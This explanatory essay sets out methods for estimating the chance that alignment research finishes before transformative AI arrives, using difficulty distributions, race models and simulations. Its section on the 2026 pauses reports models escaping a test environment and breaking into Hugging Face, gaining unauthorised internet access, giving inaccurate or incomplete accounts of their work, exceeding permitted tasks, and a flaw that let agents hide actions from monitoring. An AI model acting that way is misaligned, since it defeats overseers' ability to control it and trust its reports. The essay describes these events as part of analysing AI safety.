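*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the total variation in forecasts came from disagreement between experts and about half from each expert's own uncertainty, across all the questions the panel had answered. If "variation" means variance, a distribution copied from one typical expert would have a standard deviation about 30% smaller than the panel's.

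Averaging the forecasters' distributions keeps both each forecaster's own uncertainty and the disagreement among them. The combined probability that the milestone has arrived by a given date is the weighted average of the forecasters' probabilities for that date. Averaging their medians and drawing one new curve around the result loses much of the disagreement.

For example, a hypothetical early forecaster uses a log-normal distribution with a median of 3 years and a σ of 0.8. The late forecaster, predicting the same milestone, uses the curve fitted to the expert panel, which has a median of 31 years. The last row of the table uses a curve whose median is the average of their medians, 17 years, and whose σ is the average of their σ values.

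| | Within 3 years | Within 8 years | Within 25 years | After 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early forecaster | 50% | 89% | Over 99% | Under 1% |
| Late forecaster | 1% | 10% | 42% | 33% |
| Average of the two distributions | 26% | 49% | 71% | 16% |
| One curve around the average median | 3% | 21% | 66% | 12% |

Averaging the medians reduces the chance of arrival within three years from 26% to 3%, although one of the two forecasters thinks arrival that soon is as likely as not. It also reduces the chance of a wait of more than 50 years. The resulting distribution is centred on a date that neither forecaster thinks especially likely.

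Equal weights are a reasonable start, but there is some evidence for changing them. The panel may be underestimating the pace of progress. In spring 2026, its experts' median forecast was that by the end of the year AI would have an 80% success rate on software tasks that take a skilled person 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added a model that had already reached 3.1 hours. The AI Futures Project may be overestimating the pace, since by its own assessment progress has been about 70% to 90% as fast as in *AI 2027*, its 2025 scenario. Giving the forecast of earlier arrival 70% of the weight would raise the chance of arrival within three years to 35%.

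Discussion may not settle the disagreement. Lifland wrote on the AI Futures Project's blog that his biggest difference with Kokotajlo, outside the model's explicit inputs, was "a pure vibes-level difference" about where progress in coding agents was heading. In August a reader noted that their forecasts had not moved closer together, even though Kokotajlo's median for top-expert-dominating AI was by then less than two and a half years away. Lifland agreed that this was somewhat concerning. Their shared forecast in November suggests that the gap may have narrowed since then, at least on when a superhuman AI researcher will arrive.

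Averaging arrival distributions is safe when the forecasters agree on how difficult alignment is. If they disagree about both arrival and difficulty, the whole calculation should be run separately for each forecaster because, as explained earlier, averaging can create correlations that none of them believes in.

In the example, the average of the two distributions gives a 25% chance of arrival within about 3 years, 50% within about 8 and 75% within about 31. These dates are close to the 3, 8 and 25 years in the illustrative case. But three dates can't represent the whole curve, which includes a 4% chance of arrival within the first year and a 25% chance that arrival takes more than 31 years. A spreadsheet with one row for each year would include both.

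## Computing the chance of finishing in time

The simplest published answer is Dearnaley's. He takes his best guess at how much of alignment is done and projects it five years ahead, without using probability distributions.

### Projecting one best guess

Dearnaley starts from the assumption that alignment research is 10% done, or 20% if routine work is excluded. At 20% growth a year, cumulative effort is about 2.5 times as large after five years, so these figures become 25% and 50%. At 50% growth, they become 40% and 80%. None of them reaches 100%, so his answer to whether alignment will be done in time is "Very likely not".

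He chose five years because he hopes AGI is at least that far away, and he invites readers to put in their own dates. He would be much more pessimistic if it were only two years away. He thinks the research might finish given ten years, much faster growth, and a problem closer in size to steam-engine safety than to the moon landing.

His percentages are shares of the work, not probabilities of finishing. If alignment were exactly 10% done, the difficulty would be 100,000 researcher-years. After five years the field would have done about 24,900 of those, or 25% of the work, so the chance that it had finished would be zero. At 50% growth it would have done 39,600, which is still too few to finish.

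The illustrative case has the same middle difficulty but spreads the probability widely around it. The chance that the difficulty is below 24,900 is ln(2.49)/ln(100), or about 20%. At 50% growth, the chance of finishing within five years is about 30%. Dearnaley would reject most of the 20%, since a difficulty below 24,900 would mean that alignment is already at least 40% done.

A single best guess can also exaggerate what extra work achieves. Someone who was sure that the difficulty was 30,000 would think that faster growth turned certain failure within five years into certain success. In the illustrative case, faster growth adds only 10 percentage points to the chance of success. *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* shows that, for a log-uniform distribution, the effect of a given increase in effort is inversely proportional to the width of the range on a logarithmic scale. It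 recommends "moderate fatalism", which means expecting that one's work probably won't decide the outcome, but thinking that the small chance it will is worth the effort.

### A race between two constant chances

Another simple method treats alignment and AI arrival as two events that could each happen at any moment. Let k be the yearly rate at which alignment research finishes and h the yearly rate at which transformative AI arrives. If both rates stay constant and neither event affects the other, the chance that alignment comes first is

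k / (k + h).

The average wait for each event is one divided by its rate. If alignment research takes 30 years on average and transformative AI takes 5, then k is 1/30, h is 1/5, and the chance of finishing in time is one in seven, or 14%. Comparing the two averages would suggest that alignment research would finish 25 years too late.

In an online discussion, a commenter used the same reasoning to answer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody would find a simple, clean solution to alignment in time, because such insights take decades. The commenter replied that an insight that takes decades on average could still come on the first day, and thought there was a "10-20% chance or so" of having it in time if only years were left.

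Someone else objected that a clean solution would probably need several insights. This greatly lowers the chance of finishing in time, even if the average total wait stays at 30 years. If two insights must come one after the other and each takes 15 years on average, the chance that both arrive before AI is 1/4 × 1/4, or about 6%. With three that average 10 years each, it is about 4%.

Mathematics provides some evidence about how long research problems take to solve. Hisano and Sornette (2012), in *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures*, studied 144 conjectures from a list on Wikipedia, of which mathematicians had settled 60. A constant 1% chance of being settled each year fitted the data reasonably well, which means an average wait of 100 years. If alignment research had the same yearly chance of finishing and transformative AI took 5 years on average, the chance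 of finishing in time would be about 5%.

Hisano and Sornette could not rule out alternatives to a constant rate of proof, including a log-normal distribution with a median of about 67 years. The medians are similar, but the constant rate gives a 4.9% chance of a proof within five years of the conjecture, while the log-normal gives 1.5%. Their list of conjectures probably also leaves out many that mathematicians settled quickly, and the growing number of mathematicians makes the underlying pattern hard to see. Using the constant rate, adjusted for this growth, they estimated a 41% chance that someone would solve P versus NP by 2024. Nobody did, but one miss at 41% is only weak evidence against the method.

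A constant chance is also doubtful when nobody knows how hard the problem is. Wu (2026), in *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty*, models someone who divides a fixed amount of effort among approaches of unknown quality. A failure could mean that the approach was bad or that the problem is hard, so each one should make the person somewhat more pessimistic about the problem. Suppose the average wait for alignment is equally likely to be 10 years or 100 years, and the average wait for AI is 5 years. The chance of finishing in time is 19% today. If neither happens within five years, the chance falls to 16%, because the 100-year average is now more likely.

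Assuming a constant arrival rate causes a similar problem. With an average wait of 5 years, it implies an 18% chance that transformative AI arrives in the first year and a 14% chance that it takes more than 10 years, which is a distribution few forecasters would choose.

The race can be related exactly to researcher-years. If the researcher-years needed to finish alignment follow a Pareto distribution with shape α, and cumulative researcher-years grow at a continuous rate g, then alignment finishes at a constant rate of α × g. With 20% annual growth, an average wait of 30 years corresponds to an α of about 0.18.

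### Comparing two sampled dates

The chance can also be estimated without assuming constant rates. *Safety timelines*, a 2022 post from Apart Research, repeatedly drew one date from a distribution for when researchers will solve alignment and another from Metaculus's forecast for weakly general AI. The alignment date came first in 58.73% of the draws.

The alignment date came from a normal distribution with a median of 2037 and a standard deviation of 10 years. That median came from a meeting of fourteen people in London, very few of whom had ever considered when alignment would be solved. *Safety timelines* states in a footnote that the distribution is for illustration only, so the two decimal places don't indicate real precision.

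This normal distribution also gives a 6.7% chance that researchers solved alignment before mid-2022, although alignment was still unsolved then. The calculation counts all those draws as successes, and removing them lowers the estimate to about 56%.

The error would be much larger today. In mid-2026, Metaculus's median for weakly general AI was between September 2027 and August 2028. If such a system arrived at the start of 2028, the same normal distribution would give an 18% chance that alignment came first. But 15 of those 18 percentage points are the chance that someone solved alignment before late 2026. If no one has solved it by then, the chance is about 4%.

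One reader suggested estimating the alignment date from how long similar research projects have taken, for example by following up old grants from DARPA, the American defence research agency. That would be better than asking a room of people, but a distribution over dates doesn't include the reasons for them. If the field doubled its growth rate, nobody could tell how far to move the 2037 date without first estimating how much work remains.

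### The full sum over arrival dates

The full calculation keeps effort, difficulty and arrival separate. For each possible arrival date t, it multiplies the probability of that date by the chance that cumulative effort has reached the required amount by then:

chance of finishing in time = sum over t of Pr(T = t) × Pr(D ≤ E(t)).

Multiplying the two probabilities assumes that difficulty does not depend on the arrival date. In the illustrative case there are only three dates.

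| Arrival | Probability | Cumulative effort | Chance of having finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 25% | 17,300 | 11.9% |
| 8 years | 50% | 43,000 | 31.7% |
| 25 years | 25% | 954,000 | 99.0% |

The weighted average is 0.25 × 11.9% + 0.5 × 31.7% + 0.25 × 99.0%, or 43.6%. (With more decimal places it is 43.5%.)

More than half of this comes from the late date, which has only a quarter of the probability. The 99% is also the least reliable figure in the table. The late date happens to fall just before effort reaches the upper limit of the difficulty range, when success becomes certain.

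The field would also need about 174,000 researchers by year 25. If it grew for ten years and then levelled off at about 11,000 researchers, cumulative effort by year 25 would be about 231,000. The chance of finishing by then would be 68% instead of 99%, and the overall chance would fall to 36%.

Extra work matters most if AI arrives early. Another 1,000 researcher-years would add about 1.2 percentage points to the chance of finishing within three years, 0.5 points within eight, and 0.02 within twenty-five. As the Future of Humanity Institute (2015) explained in a technical report, there is less time if the solution is needed early, so less work gets done in total and each extra unit counts for more.

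A simulation gives the same answer and is easier to extend:

```
successes = 0
repeat 100,000 times:
    T = 3, 8 or 25, with probabilities 0.25, 0.50 and 0.25
    E = 10,000 × 1.2^T
    U = random number between 0 and 1
    D = 10,000 × 100^U
    if E ≥ D: successes = successes + 1
print successes / 100,000
```

The printed result should usually be within 0.3 percentage points of 43.5%. For a Pareto distribution with an α of 0.30, the line for D becomes 10,000 / U^(1/0.30). A forecaster with a full timeline distribution can draw T from that distribution instead.

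The chance of finishing in time depends heavily on the timeline. The two hypothetical forecasters had median arrival dates 3 and 31 years away. With the difficulty and growth rate of the illustrative case, the first forecaster's full distribution gives a 16% chance of finishing in time, and the second's gives 81%. The average of their distributions gives 48%, somewhat more than the three dates do.

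A shortcut for the illustrative case is to multiply the constant yearly gain of just under 4 percentage points by the average arrival date of 11 years. This works only if difficulty is log-uniform, growth is steady and no arrival dates fall beyond the limit. With the Pareto distribution, using the average date would give 45%, while the full sum gives 40%.

### Changing only the shape of the difficulty distribution

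Cotton-Barratt proposed using a log-uniform distribution to value research, but left open what would happen if the difficulty were log-normal. The effect on the chance of finishing in time depends mostly on the distribution's width. All four distributions in this table have a median of about 100,000 researcher-years.

| Difficulty | Arrival in 3 years | Arrival in 8 years | Arrival in 25 years | Overall |
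|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 100,000 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 25% |
| Log-normal, σ = 0.5 | 0.02% | 5% | Almost 100% | 27% |
| Log-uniform, 10,000 to 1,000,000 | 12% | 32% | 99% | 44% |
| Pareto, α = 0.30 | 15% | 35% | 75% | 40% |

The narrow log-normal puts about two thirds of its probability between 61,000 and 165,000. The field will almost certainly have done less work than this range if AI arrives in three years, and more if it arrives in twenty-five. With such a narrow estimate of the difficulty of alignment, the chance of finishing in time therefore depends almost entirely on when AI arrives. The answer of 27% is only slightly above the 25% chance of a late arrival, and raising that chance to 40% would raise the answer to just over 40%.

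A wider distribution raises the chance of finishing when the field won't reach the median in time. After eight years the field will have done 43,000 researcher-years, less than half of the median. With the narrow log-normal, the chance that this is enough is only 5%. Widening the curve to a σ of 1 moves probability away from the middle in both directions, including below 43,000, and raises the chance to about 20%.

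A wider distribution instead lowers the chance of finishing when the median is less than the time available. *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* gives the example of someone with a fixed budget who wants to complete one project. One project will certainly cost slightly less than the budget. Another has the same expected cost but could turn out much cheaper or much more expensive. The person should choose the first, because uncertainty can only lower the chance of success. Similarly, if transformative AI arrives in 25 years, the narrow distribution gives an almost 100% chance of finishing in time, while the Pareto gives 75%.

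Greater uncertainty about the difficulty can raise the estimated chance of success, but only by giving more weight to the possibility that alignment is much easier than the best guess. A forecaster should therefore check whether that possibility is believable. In the illustrative case, 20 of the 32 percentage points for an arrival in eight years come from difficulties below 25,000, which Dearnaley nearly rules out. Lowering the probability of those difficulties to 5%, as in the earlier example, reduces the overall chance from 44% to 35%.

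A commenter on *Expected impact of a career in AI safety* proposed directly estimating the benefit of each doubling of cumulative effort, and considered a 5% to 10% relative reduction in risk per doubling. If we treat the risk as the chance of not finishing, this gives a Pareto distribution with α between 0.07 and 0.15. With the illustrative case's growth and arrival dates, the overall chance of finishing in time is then between 13% and 24%. By comparison, the first doubling in the illustrative case lowers the chance of not finishing by 15%.

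Another commenter doubted that any such formula could describe alignment research. For example, someone might think that an organisation could solve the problem but no individual could. A hundred times as much talent, arranged in the right way, might then achieve far more than seven separate doublings would suggest.

### Why the upper tail hardly changes the result

The Pareto distribution in the table gives a 25% chance that the difficulty is above one million and a 3% chance that it is above one billion. Yet its overall chance of finishing in time is only three or four percentage points lower than the log-uniform distribution's, which gives no chance of a difficulty above one million.

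Every difficulty too great for the field to overcome before transformative AI arrives counts as the same failure. If transformative AI arrives in eight years, the field will not finish whether the difficulty is 200,000 researcher-years or 200 million, so moving probability from the first to the second doesn't change the chance of finishing in time. The tail of the difficulty distribution can matter only in the late-arrival case, when the field will have done almost a million researcher-years of work.

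Stretching the upper half of the log-uniform distribution to end at 100 million instead of 1 million, while keeping the lower half the same, reduces the overall chance from 44% to 35%. If every difficulty in the upper half were out of reach, the chance would be 31%. So no upper tail, however heavy, can reduce the illustrative answer by more than about 12 points as long as the lower half stays the same.

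The Pareto distribution also has slightly more probability close to the effort already spent. That adds 3 or 4 percentage points to the chance of finishing by each of the two earlier dates and partly offsets the loss at the late date.

Raising the upper limit of a log-uniform distribution has a larger effect, but it also makes every range of difficulty below the old limit less likely. With a limit of 10,000,000 researcher-years, the median rises to about 316,000 and the overall chance of finishing in time is 29%. So when people argue about whether alignment could take ten million researcher-years, they are often indirectly arguing about how likely it is to take fewer than forty thousand.

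The tail matters much more for other questions, such as the average amount of work required. That average is about 113,000 researcher-years with the narrow log-normal and 215,000 with the log-uniform. With the Pareto, difficulties below a billion researcher-years alone contribute 13.5 million to the average, and larger ones make it infinite. Yet the log-uniform and the Pareto give nearly the same chance of finishing in time.

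The tail also matters for anyone who expects AI to arrive late or wants a long delay. If cumulative effort somehow kept growing at 20% a year, moving AI's arrival from 25 to 50 years away would raise the chance of finishing in time by one percentage point under the log-uniform distribution and 19 points under the Pareto.

### Which inputs matter most

The next table shows the effect of changing one input to the illustrative case at a time. It ranks the inputs by the difference between the lowest and highest answers each one produces.

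| Input | Settings compared | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Easy and impossible cases | 5% easy and 50% impossible; 60% easy and 5% impossible | 25% to 75% |
| Arrival dates | All three halved; all three doubled | 22% to 63% |
| Upper limit of difficulty | 10,000,000; 100,000 | 29% to 63% |
| Future growth in researchers | 10% a year; 50% a year | 31% to 56% |
| Shortest possible sequence of research | 10 years; no minimum | 25% to 44% |
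| Width of difficulty, same median | Narrow log-normal; log-uniform | 27% to 44% |
| Effort so far | 3,600; 27,000 | 36% to 49% |
| AI help in the last two years | None; five times the output | 44% to 57% |
| Upper half of the difficulty range | Out of reach; unchanged | 31% to 44% |
| Chance that alignment is at least 40% done | 5%; 20% | 35% to 44% |

The first row gives the chance that AI is aligned on arrival, because the easy case needs no further research. In the row for effort so far, the lower limit of difficulty changes with the effort, while the upper limit stays at 1,000,000.

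The ranking depends on how far each input moves, which is a judgement about what is plausible. Halving or doubling the arrival dates is a modest change, given that published forecasts disagree by decades. A fivefold gain from AI is more speculative, and a fiftyfold gain would move that row much higher in the ranking.

Changing one input at a time also doesn't show how the inputs interact. If AI arrives in three years, raising future growth from 10% to 50% a year raises the chance of finishing only from 11% to 16%. If AI arrives in twenty-five years, the same change raises the chance from 65% to 100%. Changing both the arrival dates and the upper limit, neither of which anyone can measure well, can move the overall chance from 15% (halved dates and a limit of 10,000,000) to 87% (doubled dates and a limit of 100,000).

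### Signs of a faulty calculation

Some mistakes are easy to find from the results alone.

- **The chance of finishing is above zero when T is zero.** It should equal the probability of the easy case. Anything more means that the distribution includes dates or amounts of effort that have already passed without success, as the normal distribution around 2037 did.
- **Every arrival date gives either 0% or 100%.** The difficulty is a single number or close to one, and the answer will just repeat part of the timeline forecast.
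- **The chance equals the share of the work completed.** A project that is 50% done on the arrival date has not finished.
- **The answer changes a lot when only the largest difficulties change.** Turning 10 million researcher-years into 10 billion should make no difference unless the field could reach 10 million. The usual cause is averaging the difficulty first and comparing the average with effort.
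- **More time lowers the chance.** If nothing else changes, cumulative effort can only grow, so each later arrival date should give the same chance of having finished or a higher one.
- **Repeated simulations disagree by several points.** With 100,000 draws, the share of successes should be stable even for a heavy-tailed distribution, although the average of D may never settle.
- **The result multiplies a probability of catastrophe that already allows for safety research.** *Safety timelines* took an average estimate of 28.73% from 24 people and reduced it according to the chance that researchers had solved alignment. Its own footnote says that many such estimates already assume some safety work, so the reduction counts part of that work twice.

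## When difficulty and arrival date depend on each other

The sum over arrival dates uses the same distribution of difficulty for every date. This assumes that a forecaster who learned that transformative AI would arrive in three years would not change their mind at all about how hard it is to align. If they would, the correct sum is

chance of finishing in time = sum over t of Pr(T = t) × Pr(D ≤ E(t), given T = t).

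The difficulty distribution can now differ by arrival date. AI that arrives early might be easier or harder to align than AI that arrives late, and there are reasonable arguments for both.

### What an early arrival would suggest

If transformative AI arrives within a few years, companies will probably have built it by extending today's language models. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note, suggests that this kind of AI may be unusually safe. Language models learn a great deal about human values from human writing, which makes it easier to train them to act on those values. Teaching human goals to a system trained only to win strategy games would probably be much harder. A later arrival leaves more time for some other kind of AI to replace language models, so on this view alignment is likely to be easier if transformative AI arrives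 early.

Hubinger's worry about agents trained on long real-world tasks suggests the opposite, that alignment could be harder if transformative AI arrives early. Companies can train language models this way without waiting for a new kind of AI, and an early arrival might mean that they had done a lot of this training in a hurry.

AI could also arrive late because research on it is slow, for example if small experiments don't predict how large systems behave. Alignment researchers would probably have the same trouble, so high difficulty would go with late arrival. Alternatively, intelligence might have a simple core that somebody could discover mostly by theory. AI could then arrive suddenly and in an unfamiliar form, so high difficulty would go with early arrival.

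A later arrival also leaves more time for progress in other fields to make alignment easier. Forethought compares worlds in which AI takes over all AI research and development by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. The later dates allow 8 or 18 more years of progress in subjects such as mathematics and philosophy, and any useful ideas from them would leave less work for alignment researchers. Forethought also expects more money and people to go into safety if AI arrives later. But E(t) already includes the growth of the field, so also lowering the difficulty to reflect that growth would count it twice.

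### Work that gains or loses value

Past research loses value if AI changes, and Cook and Corlouer allow for this in their guess about language model research. A steady loss does not by itself make difficulty depend on the arrival date, because in a steadily growing field the same share of the work is recent whenever transformative AI arrives.

A sudden change in the kind of AI being built does make difficulty depend on arrival date. Suppose companies switch to a new kind of AI in year 10, and 90% of the alignment work done before then is useless for it. If transformative AI arrives in year 15, the field will have done about 154,000 researcher-years of work, but only about 98,000 will count. With the difficulty distribution of the illustrative case, the chance of having finished falls from 59% to 50%. If transformative AI arrives in year 5, before the switch, all the work done by then counts.

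Alignment research may also become more useful as transformative AI gets closer. McAleese (2022) argues in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* that researchers will become more confident that they are studying the techniques the first superintelligence will use. He also expects more capable models to understand instructions better, which should help with safety.

In an extreme version of this argument, researchers learn almost nothing about strong models by studying weak ones. Suppose only the last five years of work before arrival counted, and the field stayed at 1,800 people. It would do about 9,000 useful researcher-years of work whether AI arrived in 5 years or in 25, so the extra 20 years would not help. If the field kept growing, the extra years would help only because more people would be working in the last five.

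The arrival date may also affect how long AI systems can help with the research. Forethought expects that the later AI takes over AI research, the slower the "takeoff", the period of rapid progress that follows. One reason is that companies will probably automate software improvements first, and these are faster than improvements in chip design and production. Another is that if each improvement in AI is hard to make, progress will be slow both before and after the takeover.

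As an invented example, suppose AI multiplies alignment researchers' output by five for the last six months if transformative AI arrives in year 5, but for the last four years if it arrives in year 15. In the illustrative case, this raises the chance of finishing in time from 20% to 26% for arrival in year 5 and from 59% to 84% for arrival in year 15.

### Two worlds and two dates

An example shows how much the dependence could matter. It assumes that transformative AI arrives in either 5 or 15 years, with equal probability. Difficulty is log-uniform between 10,000 researcher-years and an upper limit of either 250,000 or 4,000,000, also with equal probability. Past effort and growth are the same as in the illustrative case. The table gives the chance that alignment research finishes before transformative AI arrives, for each combination of arrival date and upper limit.

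| | Arrival in 5 years | Arrival in 15 years |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty up to 250,000 | 28% | 85% |
| Difficulty up to 4,000,000 | 15% | 46% |

If difficulty and arrival date are independent, all four combinations are equally likely and the overall chance is 44%. If the easier problem always comes with the early date, the overall chance is the average of 28% and 46%, or 37%. If the harder problem always comes with the early date, it is the average of 15% and 85%, or 50%.

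The overall chance of finishing is higher when the harder problem is paired with the early date, because the easier problem then gets the late date and benefits more from the extra time. Ten extra years add 57 percentage points to the chance of finishing the easier problem but only 30 to the chance of finishing the harder one. This holds even though a hard problem with an early date is the worst of the four combinations.

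With enough time, the order of the three estimates reverses. If arrival is in 15 or 25 years, the easier problem has an 85% chance of being finished by the early date and is certain to be finished by the late one. The extra ten years therefore add 15 percentage points for the easier problem and 30 for the harder one. The chance of finishing in time is now 81% if the easier problem is paired with early arrival, 77% if difficulty and arrival date are independent, and 73% if the harder problem is paired with early arrival.

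### A formula with a correlation

A similar pattern appears with smooth curves. Taking logarithms of both sides of E(T) ≥ D gives

ln E(0) + gT ≥ ln D,

where g is the continuous growth rate. Suppose difficulty is log-normal, and let μ(D) and σ(D) be the mean and standard deviation of ln D. The arrival date is normal, with mean μ(T) and standard deviation σ(T). If T and ln D are jointly normal with correlation ρ, the gap between the left and right sides also follows a bell curve, and

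chance of finishing in time = Φ(m/s),

where

m = ln E(0) + gμ(T) − μ(D)

s² = σ(D)² + g²σ(T)² − 2ρgσ(T)σ(D).

Here m is the average gap between effort and difficulty, and s is the spread of that gap. A positive ρ means that harder problems tend to come with later dates. The correlation changes s but not m. When ρ is positive, effort and difficulty tend to be high or low together, so the gap varies less.

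A wider spread in the gap, like a wider difficulty distribution, raises the chance of finishing when that chance is below 50% and lowers it when it is above 50%. A positive correlation between difficulty and arrival date narrows the spread, so it has the opposite effect.

The next table uses a median difficulty of 100,000 researcher-years, a σ(D) of 1.5, and a σ(T) of 4 years. Past effort and growth are unchanged.

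| Correlation | Average arrival in 8 years | Average arrival in 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 (hard with early) | 33% | 75% |
| 0 | 31% | 79% |
| 0.5 (easy with early) | 26% | 85% |

If the average arrival date were 12.6 years away, which is when effort reaches the median difficulty, every row would show 50%. With an average of 8 years, even a perfect correlation could only move the chance that alignment research finishes first to 14% or 35%.

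The formula is more useful for finding the direction of the effect than for producing a final estimate. When the average arrival date is 8 years away, the normal curve puts 2% of its probability on dates that have already passed, and the log-normal puts 6% on difficulties below the effort already spent. A simulation can avoid both faults by first drawing a type of world, such as "language models lead directly to transformative AI", and then drawing the date and the difficulty from distributions chosen for that world.

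### When difficulty changes the date

In these examples, correlation changes which difficulties go with which dates, but not the overall distribution of either. Causation can change the distributions themselves. If alignment is hard, models may fail in ways that people notice, and companies or governments may slow down in response.

In the two-world example with independent dates, the chance that alignment research finishes first was 44%. If visible failures delay AI by three years when the problem is hard, so that it arrives in 8 or 18 years instead of 5 or 15, the chance rises to 48%. Difficulty and arrival date are now positively correlated, as they were when an easy problem was paired with early arrival, but this time the chance goes up instead of down because the delay adds time in the hard world without taking any from the easy one.

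How to allow for this depends on what the arrival forecast already includes. The AI Futures Project's dates since August leave out slowdowns, so a forecaster who starts from them should add a delay to the hard worlds. Metaculus's forecasts don't exclude slowdowns, so they should already include the delays. In the example, a forecast that includes them would give a 25% probability to each of 5, 8, 15 and 18 years. Multiplying the probabilities as if difficulty and arrival date were independent would give 50%, slightly above the correct 48%, because it would count delays that happen only in the hard world as extra time in the easy one.

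Warnings can also increase effort. McAleese expects the number of alignment researchers to grow as the problem seems more urgent. But new researchers may join too late to do much. In the illustrative case, if transformative AI arrived in year 8 and the field grew 50% a year instead of 20% for the last two years before that, the chance of finishing would rise only from 32% to 33%.

Cook and Corlouer found a much larger effect from a "fire alarm" that tells a funder exactly when AGI will arrive. Their model's measure of success was 36% higher than with no alarm when the funder could spend 10% of its money in the last six months, and 56% higher when it could spend 20% in the last year. Real warnings are much less precise, and few experienced researchers are available to hire at short notice. Cook and Corlouer also point out that spending a lot on AI safety may draw attention to AI and speed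 up investment in capabilities, which would make AGI arrive sooner.

### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI's decisions in 2026 are some evidence that unsolved alignment can slow a company down. In July, its models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by reward) for its latest models intended for release. The company kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer, partly to gather "more evidence of alignment". OpenAI said its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

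Another pause followed in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, training resumed on 1 October.

Both pauses were largely about security. OpenAI was isolating its computers better and watching its models more closely, and it had become worried that Astra, its most advanced model line, was dangerously good at hacking. A model that never tried to break its limits would need less isolation and monitoring, so the pauses were partly due to unsolved alignment, but solving it would not have removed every reason for them.

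The clearest case is GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests. It sometimes gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done, and it tended to go beyond its permitted tasks without checking back. These count as alignment failures in this calculation, and OpenAI gave them as its reason for cancelling the release. The Wall Street Journal, as quoted in The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, called the decision one of the clearest signs yet that misbehaving agents could slow the industry.

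The delay was short, as OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, nearly two months after it cancelled the earlier version (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026). OpenAI had not solved the problem by then. Its own report, quoted in Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, says the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work.

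The two training pauses lasted about 25 days in total. In the illustrative case, they would raise the chance of finishing in time by about a quarter of a percentage point if they delayed transformative AI by the full 25 days, which is unlikely.

The arrival date depends on which developer builds transformative AI first. Suppose one company would build it in 60 months and its closest rival in 63. If the first company stops for a year and the rival carries on, transformative AI arrives only three months later. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, seemed to have rivals in mind when he talked about preparing for "the same kind of development happening outside of OpenAI", as quoted in Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). A company can also cancel a release but keep using the model for its own research, in which case work on the next model continues.

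One company's failures could still delay the whole field if they led to common rules or an agreement to slow down. Bloomberg notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic have said pacing development would make sense, though it also describes them as "locked in a heated battle" for business customers. A pause may also help alignment research by more than the length of the delay. When OpenAI moved its Astra work to more secure systems in August, it moved safety and alignment work first.

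This feedback depends on people noticing the failures. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research found a weakness in OpenAI's internal system that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified this. If alignment is hard because models learn to hide what they are doing, companies may see no reason to pause. Forecasters should therefore not assume that delays will be longest where alignment is hardest.

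### Forecasts of outcomes for each date

A forecaster could avoid assuming independence by stating a separate chance of success for each arrival date. Few people have published forecasts in this form.

Forethought comes fairly close. It thinks an AI takeover is less likely if AI arrives later, even after allowing for the possibility that today's language models are unusually safe. But it gives no probabilities of takeover, only estimates of how good the future would be without one, which depend on matters such as wars and whether a few people seize power. One of the note's two forecasters estimated that this future would be worth 29% more if AI arrived in 2035 rather than 2027, and the other estimated 54% more. They said they might have ranked the dates differently on another day.

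In 2022 McAleese guessed that a superintelligence built immediately would have a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each further year of alignment research would lower this by about one percentage point. His estimates imply a 43% risk for 2029 and 21% for 2051, with the problem solved after about 50 years. He thought diminishing returns, a growing field and more relevant research would together make the decline roughly linear. He added that the average rate of progress would be linear even if progress itself was not. But any path has an average rate, so this does not show that an early year of research lowers the risk as much as a late one.

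McAleese asked what would happen if people delayed superintelligence, so his figure of one point a year covers only the effect of having more time. The sum over arrival dates must also account for what each date implies about the difficulty of the research. If AI arrives in 2051 without anyone having delayed it, the late date is evidence about what kind of AI it is and how hard the research turned out to be.

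For now, forecasters have to supply their own difficulty distribution for each date. In the illustrative case, someone who expects later AI to be harder to align might set the upper limit of difficulty at 250,000 researcher-years for arrival in 3 years, 1,000,000 for arrival in 8, and 4,000,000 for arrival in 25. The overall chance of finishing in time is then 39%. Swapping the first and last limits gives 43%, as does keeping the three limits and their probabilities but making them independent of the date.

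## What more time, people or money would change

One can also compare actions by changing an input to the sum over arrival dates, such as the dates themselves or the number of researchers, and running the sum again. The illustrative case gave a 44% chance that alignment research finishes before transformative AI arrives.

| Change | Arrival in 3 years | Arrival in 8 years | Arrival in 25 years | Overall |
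|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12% | 32% | 99% | 44% |
| Every arrival two years later | 20% | 40% | 100% | 50% |
| Twice as many researchers from today | 20% | 44% | 100% | 52% |
| Growth of 50% a year for two years, then 20% | 15% | 39% | 100% | 48% |
| Growth of 50% a year throughout | 16% | 54% | 100% | 56% |
| Two years later and growth of 50% throughout | 30% | 71% | 100% | 68% |

### Delay compared with faster growth

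In September 2026, Dario Amodei called for AI companies to slow down. A slowdown might give alignment research an extra year or two. In the illustrative case, one extra year raises the chance of finishing in time to 47%, and two raise it to 50%. These figures assume that the slowdown delays whichever developer would have been first, and that alignment research continues at full speed.

Two extra years add 8 percentage points to the chance of finishing in time, whether AI would otherwise have arrived in 3 years or 8. Faster growth adds 4 points if AI arrives in 3 years and 22 if it arrives in 8. The two add the same amount if AI would otherwise have arrived in about four and a half years.

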